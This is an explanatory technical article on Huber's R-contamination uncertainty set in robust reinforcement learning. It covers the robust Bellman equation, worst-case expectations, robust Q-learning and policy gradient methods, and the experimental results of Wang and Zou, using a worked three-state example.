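# Huber's R-contamination model in robust reinforcement learning: arbitrary transitions and worst-case pessimism

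## Robust reinforcement learning and Huber's contamination model

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that develops behaviour that still works when the environment differs from the one in which a system learned. A common method is to define a set of possible environments and choose the behaviour with the best result in the worst of them. The R-contamination model defines one such set, in which the environment usually behaves as the simulator predicts, but at each step there is a probability R that the next state comes from an arbitrary distribution instead. Peter Huber developed the model in robust statistics in the 1960s to describe measurements that contain a small share of gross errors.

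### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s' with probability p(s'|s,a), and the agent receives a reward r(s,a,s'). The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action if the agent randomises.

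A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the weighted rewards that follow. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), 1−γ was originally, in the models of the 1950s, the probability of leaving the process at each step, with no reward afterwards. With that probability of leaving, the process runs for 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This number is the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

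A small example from the same notes has three states, labelled here start, good and bad. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Both the good and the bad state lead straight back to the start, and only the good state gives a reward, of 1. If a policy reaches the good state with probability q each time it leaves the start, the value of the start is γq + γ³q + γ⁵q + … = γq/(1−γ²). With γ = 0.9 this is about 4.74q. An agent whose simulator has p = 0.6 will therefore learn to take action 1, which gives a value of 2.84, over action 2, which gives 1.89.

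### A policy for the worst case

If p is 0.2 in the real environment, action 1 is worth only 0.95, while action 2 would have earned 3.79, and nothing in training indicated this. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, give two ordinary reasons for such a gap: the simulator may be inaccurate, and the environment may change over time. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, points out that transition probabilities estimated from historical data also carry statistical error, which common practice ignored. The damage can be large because the best policy may be very sensitive to these probabilities, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

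A robust MDP replaces the single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of tables that the designer considers possible. The probabilities of the simulator or training environment, written p̄(s'|s,a), are the nominal transitions, and 𝒫 usually surrounds them. The problem then takes the form of a game. The agent commits to a policy, an adversary (often called Nature) picks the member of 𝒫 that is worst for that policy, and the agent wants the policy that does best under this treatment:

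max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of the expected discounted reward of π under P ]

The inner minimum is the worst-case value of the policy. In the example, a designer who knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.7 would choose action 2, because its worst-case value is 1.42 (at p = 0.7), while that of action 1 is 0.95 (at p = 0.2). If the simulator was right, however, action 2 yields 1.89 instead of the 2.84 from action 1.

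The adversary is used to compute a guarantee, which depends on the choice of 𝒫. The guarantee does not cover the true environment if 𝒫 leaves it out. Including transitions that could never occur also causes problems, because the agent gives up reward to protect itself against them. Grand-Clément describes 𝒫 as the set of all plausible transitions and gives as a simple case every table whose entries lie within some margin of the observed frequencies, with a wider margin where there are fewer observations.

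### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

With one known table of transitions, an MDP is easy to solve because the long-run problem breaks into one-step problems. The optimal value V satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is that of its best action, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p̄(s'|s,a) [ r(s,a,s') + γV(s') ], summing over next states s'

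For an arbitrary uncertainty set this decomposition can fail. Grand-Clément shows this with a version of the three-state example in which the adversary sets p to 0 or 1 once, with the same p for both actions. The best policy without memory tosses a fair coin at every visit to the start, and its worst-case value is 2.37 when γ is 0.9. An agent with memory can toss the coin once, infer p from whether it reaches the good or the bad state, and take the right action from then on, which raises the value to 4.29. The best decision now depends on the past, so a recursion over states alone cannot find it. For general sets, finding the best policy, or even the worst case of a given one, is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for all of them.

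Rectangularity removes the difficulty. A set is rectangular if the adversary chooses independently for each state and action, so that 𝒫 is simply the product of separate sets 𝒫(s,a). (A looser version lets the adversary link the actions within one state, but the R-contamination set of Wang and Zou has the stricter form.) Iyengar calls this "a form of an independence assumption": the distribution that the adversary picks now does not limit its choices later. For a rectangular set the optimal worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

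V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s') ( r(s,a,s') + γV(s') ) ]

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum, which relies on the adversary's choices being independent. The adversary minimises the sum of the first reward and all later rewards. Because its first choice doesn't constrain the later ones, it can minimise the later rewards separately for each next state, which gives V(s'). It then has to choose only one distribution, for the current state and action. If the choices were linked, the adversary might have to accept a poor choice in one state to get a good one in another, and the minimum could not move inside the sum.

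The equation also gives a way to compute V. One puts any initial guess for V into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Iyengar proves that each round multiplies the largest error over all states by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 1% of its initial value. Iyengar also shows that the agent needs neither memory nor randomisation. A policy that assigns one action to each state can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, and can attain it if there are finitely many actions.

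The robust recursion has to solve the inner minimum for every state and action in every round. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that with sets based on likelihood or entropy, it takes almost the same amount of computation as the ordinary recursion. They also proved what they call perfect duality: the value of the game is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

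Independence has its own drawback, since it may give the adversary more freedom than the real environment allows. The last two columns of the table show how much this matters in the three-state example. They compare an adversary who must use one p between 0.2 and 0.7 for both actions with one who may use a different p for each.

| Policy at the start | Value at p = 0.6 | Worst case, one p for both actions | Worst case, separate p for each action |
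|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 2.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Always action 2 | 1.89 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Fair coin | 2.37 | 2.37 | 1.18 |

Choosing the action by a fair coin flip reaches the good state half the time for any p, provided p is the same for both actions. The rectangular adversary chooses p separately for each action. It sets p to 0.2 for action 1 and 0.7 for action 2, which makes the coin flip worse than always taking action 2.

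Iyengar raised a related worry that a rectangular adversary may pick a new distribution at each visit to the same state and action, whereas in many applications the true probabilities are fixed but unknown. He called the assumption "particularly troublesome" for problems without an end date. He showed, however, that if the policy does not change over time, an adversary that can vary its choice between visits and one that cannot lead to exactly the same worst-case value, because the first gains nothing by varying its choice. The adversary's freedom to treat each state and action separately still lowers the worst-case value.

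### Gross errors in data

This leaves open which distributions belong in 𝒫(s,a). One answer came from statistics, where the question concerned measurements rather than actions. By 1960 the statistician John Tukey had shown that standard procedures could perform badly when the data departed only slightly from the normal distribution. In one of his examples, retold in *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973), most observations come from a standard normal distribution and a small fraction from a normal distribution three times as wide. When that fraction is 10%, the efficiency of the sample mean drops to about 70%, and even the median does better. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) calls such contamination models "very handy formalizations" of a problem that Tukey was apparently the first to see clearly.

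Tukey's contaminating distribution had a definite shape. In 1964 Huber took up the task of estimating a location parameter, the centre of a distribution, and left the shape open. He assumed that each observation follows

F = (1−ε)Φ + εH

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is a known small number, and H is unknown. One can picture a biased coin before every measurement: with probability 1−ε the instrument works as it should, and with probability ε the reading comes from H. Huber then asked which estimator has the smallest error in the worst case over H, although for his main optimality result he did limit H to symmetric distributions. The estimator that came out of this treats observations near the centre as the ordinary mean does and, in Hampel's account, puts a bound on the influence of any single one.

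The following year Huber applied the same thinking to hypothesis tests. The classical probability ratio test decides between two distributions by multiplying the ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) of the probabilities they assign to each observation x. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, observes that a single ratio equal or close to zero or infinity can upset the whole product, so one bad reading may outweigh thousands of good ones. He therefore cut off every ratio at fixed lower and upper limits. He let the true distribution lie anywhere in a neighbourhood of either model and proved that, for two types of neighbourhood, the censored test is the best possible in the worst case. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) takes up his proposal for observations that arrive one at a time, where the weakness is just as serious.

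It was natural to leave H open because gross errors have no common cause and so no common distribution. Hampel lists measuring blunders, wrong decimal points, copying errors, the accidental measurement of a member of a different population, or just "something went wrong". A slipped decimal point makes a number ten times too large or too small, while a copying error can turn it into almost anything. The frequency of gross errors is easier to estimate. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors, a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain and another 2% suspected, and Hampel considered 5–10% wrong values "the rule rather than the exception". A statistician in this position knows roughly how often the data are wrong but not how, and Huber's model expresses this by fixing ε and leaving H free.

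### Corrupted training data and altered transitions

Reinforcement learning has borrowed the model for two problems. In the first, contamination affects the data from which the agent learns, much as in Huber's own work. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, study an attacker who falsifies a fraction ε of the rewards that an agent observes but leaves the transitions unchanged. Even a small ε can push the estimates of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much discounted reward each action will bring, arbitrarily far from the truth. In one of their constructions, an action always gives a reward of d. If d is 1 and the attacker replaces 5% of the observed rewards with −59, the average observed reward becomes −2. The opposite attack on the other action, whose true reward is −1, raises its observed average to 2, and the agent learns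 to prefer the wrong action.

The defence also follows Huber's tradition. Maity and Mitra keep the history of rewards for each state and action, move extreme values closer to the rest, and then take the average. Part of the remaining error fades as training continues, but another part, of order √ε, is probably unavoidable, they argue. The defence works because the attack corrupts only the recorded rewards and leaves the environment unchanged, so an agent that isn't misled by the false rewards can act as well as it would have without the attack.

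The R-contamination model of robust reinforcement learning belongs to the second problem, which concerns deployment. Wang and Zou assume that the training samples are accurate but come from an environment somewhat different from the one where the agent will act. They apply the contamination model from Huber's 1965 paper to the transition distribution p̄(·|s,a), so that with probability R the next state may be drawn from any distribution over the states. (They work with costs, so their adversary maximises; with rewards it minimises.) There is no outlier to trim, because after a contaminated transition the agent really is in the new state and has to continue from there. More training data from the simulator would not reveal where that state might be, so the only protection is to choose actions in advance that leave the agent less exposed.

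The argument for leaving the contaminating distribution H unrestricted is somewhat weaker when contamination represents events rather than errors in records. A mistyped number can take almost any value, but a robot that slips on a wet floor ends up near where it stood. Outside reinforcement learning, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) give another reason to restrict H when Huber's model is used for deployment. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, they point out that when losses are unbounded, an adversary who can place even a small share of the probability anywhere can make the worst case infinite, so that every decision looks equally bad. They therefore use data to learn a region that holds most of the probability and confine the contamination to it. An MDP with finitely many states and bounded rewards avoids an infinite worst case, since no value can fall below the smallest reward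 times the effective horizon, but its worst case may still depend on a jump that no real environment could make.

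## How the R-contamination set is built

For each state s and action a, Wang and Zou take the nominal distribution p̄(·|s,a) and mix it with a contaminating distribution q in the proportions 1−R and R. The set contains every mixture that can arise this way:

𝒫(s,a) = { (1−R)p̄(·|s,a) + Rq : q any distribution over the whole state space }

The designer chooses R, a number between 0 and 1, before training. With R = 0, the set contains only the nominal transitions, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. With R = 1, the set contains every possible distribution, so the nominal transitions no longer matter. Because the full uncertainty set is rectangular, the adversary may choose a different q for each state and action.

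### Lower bounds and extreme points

A second description of the set does without q. A distribution p belongs to 𝒫(s,a) exactly when

p(s') ≥ (1−R)p̄(s'|s,a) for every state s'

Every mixture (1−R)p̄ + Rq satisfies these inequalities, because adding Rq to (1−R)p̄ cannot make any entry smaller. Conversely, if p satisfies all the inequalities, then p − (1−R)p̄ has no negative entries and sums to R, so dividing it by R gives the required probability distribution q. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalence for general spaces, where the bound has to hold for every event rather than every single state.

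The adversary can therefore remove at most a fraction R of any nominal probability, and it can reassign the freed probability to any next states. The highest probability it can give to a state is (1−R)p̄(s'|s,a) + R, a bound that *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) gives for the same model in a different application. With R = 0.1, a next state with a nominal probability of 50% keeps at least 45%, while one with a nominal probability of one in a million can rise to about 10%.

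In the three-state example with p = 0.6, action 1 always moves the agent out of the start state in the nominal environment. If R is 0.1, the start, good and bad states have probabilities of at least 0, 0.54 and 0.36, and the adversary distributes the remaining 0.1. The extreme points of the set are the distributions in which a single state receives all of that 0.1. The last column of the table gives the expected value of the next state. It uses the state values for an agent that always takes action 1 in the nominal environment with γ = 0.9, which are 2.84 for the start state, 3.56 for the good state and 2.56 for the bad state.

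| State that receives the free 0.1 | Probability of start | Probability of good | Probability of bad | Expected value of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal transitions) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.16 |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 3.13 |
| Good | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 3.20 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 3.10 |

The distributions over three states form a triangle, and each corner assigns probability 1 to one next state. The contamination set is a copy of that triangle at a tenth of the size, with the three extreme points as its corners. The same holds in higher dimensions. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) describes the contaminated class as the convex hull of such points, one for each possible outcome, so every member is a weighted average of them.

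p̄ usually lies off the centre of the set, although Wang and Zou call it the centroid. In one of Cozman's examples, a car battery is old with probability 0.75 and new with probability 0.25. With a contamination share of 0.2, the extreme points are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), so the probability of an old battery can fall by 0.15 but rise by only 0.05. In the three-state example, p̄ lies on an edge of the small triangle because the nominal probability of staying at the start is zero and can only rise.

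### The worst-case expectation

To use the set in the robust Bellman equation, one has to find the member that gives the lowest expected value of the next state. Wang and Zou let the immediate payoff depend only on the current state and action, so the adversary cannot influence it and only the values V(s') matter. For any mixture p = (1−R)p̄ + Rq, the expectation splits into two parts:

Σ p(s')V(s') = (1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + R Σ q(s')V(s')

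The first part is the same for every q. The sum in the second part is a weighted average of the values, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when q puts all its probability on a state with that value. The minimum is therefore

(1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + R min V

where min V is the lowest value of any state. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this form with rewards. The robust Bellman equation becomes

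V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1−R) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + γR min V ]

For action 1 in the example, the formula gives 0.9 × 3.16 + 0.1 × 2.56 = 3.10, which matches the lowest entry in the table. This is one round of the calculation, starting from the nominal values. Repeating it until the values settle gives the start a worst-case value of 2.44, compared with 2.84 in the nominal environment.

Because min V does not depend on s or a, the adversary can send the whole share R to the same lowest-value state wherever the agent is and whatever it does. If several states tie for the lowest value, any of them will do. In the example, the lowest-value state is the bad state. The nominal transitions lead from both the good and the bad state directly back to the start, but the worst member of the set moves the agent directly from good to bad with probability 0.1 and keeps it in the bad state with the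 same probability. A different policy may have a different worst state, because the values depend on the policy. The adversary's target could also vary with s and a if the reward depended on the next state, since the adversary would then minimise r(s,a,s') + γV(s') instead of V(s').

Sometimes the worst state is known in advance. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a fail state, such as the end of a game, where the reward is zero and which the agent can never leave. If no reward is negative, the lowest value is then zero and the last term of the equation disappears. The assumption exempts the fail state from contamination, because the unrestricted set would let the agent leave it with probability R. This exemption doesn't change the worst case, since an adversary would keep the agent in the fail state anyway.

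### Why any state can follow any other

The definition requires only that q be a probability distribution over the state space. Its support need not lie within that of p̄, so q can put probability on states that the simulator never reaches from s under any sequence of actions. The definition also doesn't depend on the distance between states. In a maze, the adversary can move the agent to the next cell or to one at the far end, and it picks whichever has the lower value. Finally, the permitted q are the same for every action, so a car faces the same possible jumps with the same probability whether it brakes or accelerates.

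Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that many of these transitions are implausible. In their example, an unexpected gust may come from any direction and with any strength, but it pushes a drone to a nearby position, while the R-contamination set allows the drone to reappear anywhere. Reducing R lowers the probability of such a jump but doesn't limit its distance. The set is hard to reconcile with Grand-Clément's description of an uncertainty set as the collection of plausible transitions, unless a jump to any state is plausible.

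A jump can also happen at every step, even if the adversary must keep to one fixed table of transitions. The probability that an agent completes n steps without a jump is (1−R)ⁿ. With R = 0.1, this is about 12% for 20 steps, and the expected number of jumps is two. With R = 0.01, it is still only 37% for 100 steps. To keep the probability at 90% over 20 steps, the designer would have to set R to about 0.005. The 5–10% of gross errors that Hampel found normal in data would therefore be a severe assumption about transitions, at least for tasks that last more than a few steps.

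### Unbounded state spaces

The formula for the worst case requires a lowest value. Suppose an agent has to keep a vehicle near position 0 on an infinite line and receives the reward −x² at position x. No reward is positive, so the value of position x is at most −x². If R is 0.01 and the adversary moves the vehicle to x = 1,000, the contaminated part of the expectation is at most −10,000. At x = 1,000,000 it is at most −10 billion, and the adversary can always move the vehicle further out. The worst-case expectation is therefore minus infinity for every action and any R above zero, so the objective can't rank actions. The proof by Chen and colleagues uses the same kind of sequence, in which the adversary puts its share of the probability on worse and worse points.

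Bounded rewards prevent this even with infinitely many states, but there may still be no worst state. If the values approach their infimum without reaching it, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the worst-case expectation, but no distribution attains it. The formula still holds with inf V in place of min V.

A computer can search only a finite number of points, but Chen and colleagues show that taking the worst of a random sample doesn't avoid the problem. They consider a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand, where each unsold unit costs 3 and each missing unit costs 8. Whatever the shop orders, the worst demand in the sample costs it at least about 2.2 times the gap between the lowest and highest demand sampled. If demand has no upper limit, this gap and the worst-case cost keep growing as the sample grows, so the result depends on how many points the designer draws.

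If the designer bounds the state space by hand, the result depends on the bound. In the vehicle problem, limiting positions to 10 units from the centre makes the worst single-step reward −100, and a limit of 100 units makes it −10,000. Finite models have a milder version of this problem, because min V is taken over every state the designer has listed. Suppose the designer adds a fourth state to the three-state model, with a reward of −100 and a transition back to the start, and no nominal transition reaches it. Calculated from the nominal values again with R = 0.1, the worst-case expectation after action 1 drops from 3.10 to −6.90, although the simulator behaves as before.

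### Why researchers leave q arbitrary

*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) recommends the set for systems that suffer from random perturbations, adversarial attacks and outliers in sampling. In an earlier paper, Wang and Zou also mention experiments with adversarial training, in which something deliberately disturbs the agent as it learns. The frequency of such events is easier to estimate than their effect, as with Huber's gross errors.

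The model fits attacks best, since an attacker looks for the state that does the most damage. But only an attacker who can put the system into any state at will has as much power as the model's adversary. Random faults don't target the worst state, and treating them as if they did is a precaution for when their distribution is unknown. Outliers in sampling are closer to Huber's original problem of errors in data.

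The other reason is computational. Banerjee and Tsukamoto adopt the set because the exact uncertainty set is rarely known in practice and this one is tractable, and Wang and Zou call it "more clean and straightforward" than the alternatives. According to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), the worst-case expectation can be computed directly for the contamination set, whereas a set based on the Wasserstein distance requires a dual formulation, a second optimisation problem with the same solution. In a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a set without a closed form may require 10,000 minimisations per round. The contamination set requires one search per round for the smallest of 1,000 numbers, and the result applies to all states and actions.

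The formula is also linear in the nominal transitions, which helps when the agent doesn't know them and has to learn from samples. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses this property to estimate the worst case by ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. If the simulator moves to s', the agent can compute (1−R)V(s') + R min V, and the average over many samples approaches the worst-case expectation for a fixed V.

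Most of these advantages remain if q is restricted to a smaller region of the state space. The lowest value in that region then replaces min V, and Chen and colleagues prove the formula in this more general form. The formula remains linear in the nominal transitions when the region is fixed in advance. If the region varies with the current state, the agent has to find a separate minimum for each state, which takes more computation but still requires no optimisation over distributions. The main reason to leave q unrestricted is therefore that the designer knows little about where a fault or an attack could lead.

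## Learning a robust policy under R-contamination

The worst case is linear in p̄, so an agent can estimate it from one observed transition at a time. This made the R-contamination set popular for learning from samples. An earlier method for other sets had to use a larger set and limit the discount factor to make up for the unknown probabilities.

### Confidence regions around an unknown centre

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, assume that the designer knows how far the real environment may deviate from the simulator, but not the simulator's own probabilities. For each state and action, the designer chooses a confidence region U of possible deviations x, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, and the uncertainty set consists of all p̄ + x. The worst-case expectation then splits into two parts:

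min over p of Σ p(s')V(s') = Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + min over x in U of Σ x(s')V(s')

The agent can estimate the nominal part from samples, as ordinary Q-learning does, and compute the correction from U and its current value estimates.

A deviation x is permitted only if p̄ + x is a probability distribution, with every entry between zero and one. The permitted deviations therefore depend on p̄, which the agent doesn't know. Roy and colleagues drop this requirement and optimise over a larger proxy region, which can include deviations that would make some probabilities negative. β is the greatest distance between a point in the proxy region and the nearest permitted deviation. Their robust Q-learning converges if γ(1+β) < 1, with a remaining error of at most γβ/(1−γ(1+β)) relative to the largest correct value.

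With γ = 0.9, β must be below 0.11, and β = 0.05 already allows an error of 82%. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.01. The error bound is zero only if β is zero, which requires p̄ to be far enough from the edge of the set of all distributions that adding any deviation in the region still gives a valid distribution. This condition fails whenever some next state has a nominal probability of zero, as in most grid worlds. In the three-state example, a ball of radius r gives β ≈ 1.63r, so a discount factor of 0.99 limits the radius to about 0.006. Wang and Zou add that the relaxed set is no longer centred on the simulator, which makes robustness to that set hard to justify.

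### Robust Q-learning from single transitions

Wang and Zou estimate the uncertainty set instead of relaxing it. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry Q(s,a) for each state and action, and V(s) is the largest entry for state s. When action a in state s leads to s', they contaminate the distribution that puts all its probability on s', which is a rough estimate of p̄(·|s,a) but correct on average. The agent then uses the single-sample worst case to update its table:

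Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + γ(1−R)V(s') + γR min V ]

where the step size α determines how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets.

In the three-state example with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, γ(1−R) = 0.81 and γR = 0.09. Suppose the table currently holds the nominal values of 2.84 for the start, 3.56 for the good state and 2.56 for the bad state. The agent takes action 1 at the start, receives no reward and reaches the good state. The target is 0 + 0.81 × 3.56 + 0.09 × 2.56 = 3.11, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use 0.9 × 3.56 = 3.20. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for action 1 changes from 2.84 to 0.9 × 2.84 + 0.1 × 3.11 = 2.87.

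If the agent had arrived in the bad state, both methods would have used a target of 2.30, because that state already has the lowest value. The robust target therefore averages 0.6 × 3.11 + 0.4 × 2.30 = 2.79, slightly below the current entry of 2.84. Over many visits, this entry and the other values fall until the start state's value reaches its worst case of 2.44. The agent never experiences a contaminated transition and learns about the jump only from the lowest value in its table.

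The same shortcut gives the wrong answer for many other uncertainty sets. A total variation set lets the adversary move a share of the probability away from any next states, so it takes from the best ones first. With a share of 0.1, the adversary in the example would move 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, for an expected next value of 3.06. An agent that computes the worst case around each observed state and averages the results gets 3.10, which is too high because it takes probability from both states instead of only the good one. Under contamination, the adversary scales down all nominal probabilities by the same factor, so the average is correct.

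The method also uses little memory. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10,000 entries, while a full table of nominal transition probabilities would have 10 million.

### Convergence and sample size

Wang and Zou prove that, for any discount factor below 1, the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal worst-case values if the step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The proof is short because the average target equals the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation, which Iyengar had shown to shrink errors, and the sampling noise around that average has bounded variance.

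They also bound the number of transitions T that the agent needs for a given accuracy. With a suitably small constant step size, every entry is within 3ε of its correct value with high probability once

T ≥ c [ 1/(μ(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t/(μ(1−γ)) ] × logarithmic factors

Here c is a constant, and μ is the share of time that the agent spends on the state-action pair it visits least. The mixing time t is roughly how long the agent's starting point affects where it is. Halving the error takes about four times as many transitions. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the leading term by 100,000.

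This bound matches, up to a constant factor, the one that Li and colleagues proved for ordinary Q-learning in 2020, so protecting against contamination does not weaken the guarantee in any important respect. The agent reads min V from its table instead of sampling it, so the extra term adds no sampling noise, and the factor 1−R reduces the noise in the sampled term. Equal upper bounds do not imply that the two methods learn equally fast in practice. The bound also covers only how quickly the agent solves the problem the designer chose, and would be the same if the uncertainty set described the real environment badly.

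The bound also requires that μ be positive, so the agent must keep visiting every state and action in the simulator. This matters more here than in ordinary Q-learning, where a state that the simulator never reaches doesn't affect the others. Such a state keeps its initial value throughout training, and under contamination that value enters every update if it is the lowest in the table. For example, if all entries start at zero and all rewards are positive, a single unreachable state keeps min V at zero.

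### Smoothing the minimum

When there are too many states for a table, the agent can approximate V(s) by a weighted sum of a few features of the state and learn the weights. Wang and Zou develop such a method for evaluating a fixed policy. The agent has to learn about the worst-case environment from samples of the nominal one, and this mismatch can make standard temporal-difference learning diverge when values are approximated this way. Wang and Zou therefore adapt TDC, a gradient method, to minimise a measure of how far the approximate values are from satisfying the robust Bellman equation.

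A gradient method needs a smooth objective, and min V isn't smooth. As the weights change, a different state can become the worst, and the slope then jumps. Wang and Zou replace the minimum with a LogSumExp function, which for rewards takes the form

−(1/k) log Σ exp(−kV(s)), summing over all states

This smooth minimum is never above the true minimum and, with n states, is at most log(n)/k below it. The resulting values differ from the exact worst-case values by at most γR/(1−γ) × log(n)/k. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.62 for k = 10 and 0.06 for k = 100. A larger k is more accurate but brings back the sharp bends that the smoothing was meant to remove.

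The guarantee is weaker than in the tabular case. Because the objective may have several local minima, the method is guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero, with the expected squared gradient shrinking in proportion to log(T)/√T. The sum inside the logarithm also runs over every state at every update, so the method would need a further approximation of the worst state if the state space were continuous or too large to enumerate.

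### Policy gradients

In 2022, Wang and Zou extended the approach to policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that improves its value. The worst-case value has no ordinary gradient where the worst state switches, so they derived a sub-gradient, a generalised slope that equals the gradient almost everywhere. They pointed out that an earlier derivation by other researchers was wrong because it ignored how the worst-case transitions change with the policy.

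The sub-gradient is a weighted sum of the effects of changing the policy in states the agent visits from its usual starting point and in states it visits after starting in the lowest-value state. The respective weights are 1/(1−γ+γR) and γR/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γR)]. With R = 0.1, the second weight is 47% of the total when γ = 0.9 and 91% when γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the agent therefore learns mainly how to behave after a jump to the lowest-value state, even if the simulator almost never leads there.

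If the policy is a table of action probabilities, every stationary point is a global optimum, and Wang and Zou prove that the method converges to one. They again smooth the minimum to bound the speed of convergence. With exact gradients, the smoothed method needs on the order of ε⁻³ steps for an error of ε, compared with ε⁻² for the ordinary policy gradient, so robustness raises the bound here. When the agent has to estimate the worst-case values from samples, the bound rises to ε⁻⁷ samples. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 128, compared with about 4 for robust Q-learning.

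### Tests on small environments

Wang and Zou compared robust with ordinary Q-learning on three standard tasks. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice with holes in it, in CartPole it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Taxi it collects and delivers a passenger. The agent trained by taking random actions in a perturbed environment, where the next state was uniformly random with probability p and otherwise followed the true transitions. They tested the learned policies in the unperturbed environment. Over 30 runs, robust Q-learning earned much more reward overall, and its lead grew as p and R increased. The paper plots the results as curves with the 5th and 95th percentiles but doesn't state average rewards.

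The worst-case guarantee doesn't explain this result. The contamination set contains only distributions that keep at least a share 1−R of every training probability. In the perturbed FrozenLake, any of the 16 cells can follow any other with probability at least p/16. Most of these jumps are impossible in the clean version, so the clean environment is outside the set for every R below 1. The advantage may come from the learning process. The FrozenLake runs used a step size of 0.8, so a single random jump could almost overwrite a learned value, and the robust update scales the effect of such jumps by 1−R.

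Another experiment on the perturbed FrozenLake tested learning with features. In 30 runs, robust TDC approached a stationary point much faster than ordinary TDC, which could diverge when the perturbation was large.

Wang and Zou also used Taxi to compare robust Q-learning with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a 2017 method in which a second agent learns to disturb the first. They let this adversary choose any state, which the environment then moved to with probability R, and trained the two agents in turn. The test environment sent the agent to the lowest-value state with probability p after each action. Robust Q-learning earned more reward than RARL in this test, and its results varied less. The test matches what robust Q-learning optimises, since the method looks up the worst state in its table at every update. The RARL adversary has to find that state by trial and error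 among Taxi's 500 states.

The 2022 experiments measured the worst-case value itself. For R above zero, Wang and Zou found that the robust policy gradient did much better than the ordinary one on Taxi and on Garnet problems, which are artificial MDPs with random transitions. At R = 0 the two methods performed the same. In the Garnet problems, the agent earned a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in the first state or action 2 in any other state, and nothing otherwise. A policy that always takes the rewarded action earns 1 at every step whatever the transitions are, so it is optimal in both the nominal environment and the worst case. A fully trained ordinary agent would therefore have been just as robust, so the gap between the two methods on these problems must reflect how quickly or reliably they found this policy. In a further test on Taxi, a robust actor-critic, which learns a policy together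 with estimates of its worst-case values, again beat RARL in the worst case.

### Recent algorithms that use the set

Researchers have continued to build on the R-contamination set in 2025 and 2026, usually because it leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged. In *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) drop the discount factor and maximise the long-run average reward per step, which suits tasks such as managing queues or restocking a warehouse. The usual proof of convergence fails here because it relies on discounting to shrink the errors from one round to the next. They construct a different measure of distance, which ignores constant shifts in the values, and show that errors shrink under it. They assume that, under every policy and every member of the uncertainty set, the agent can eventually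 get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle.

For the contamination set, Xu and colleagues estimate the worst case from one sampled next state, as in robust Q-learning. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, they need a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, which draws a random level n up to a fixed maximum, takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ samples and combines the worst-case estimates from different subsets to reduce the bias. In this setting, contamination makes the algorithm simpler but saves relatively few samples overall. Their Q-learning needs on the order of ε⁻² samples for all three sets, with extra logarithmic factors for total variation and Wasserstein, and their actor-critic needs about ε⁻³.

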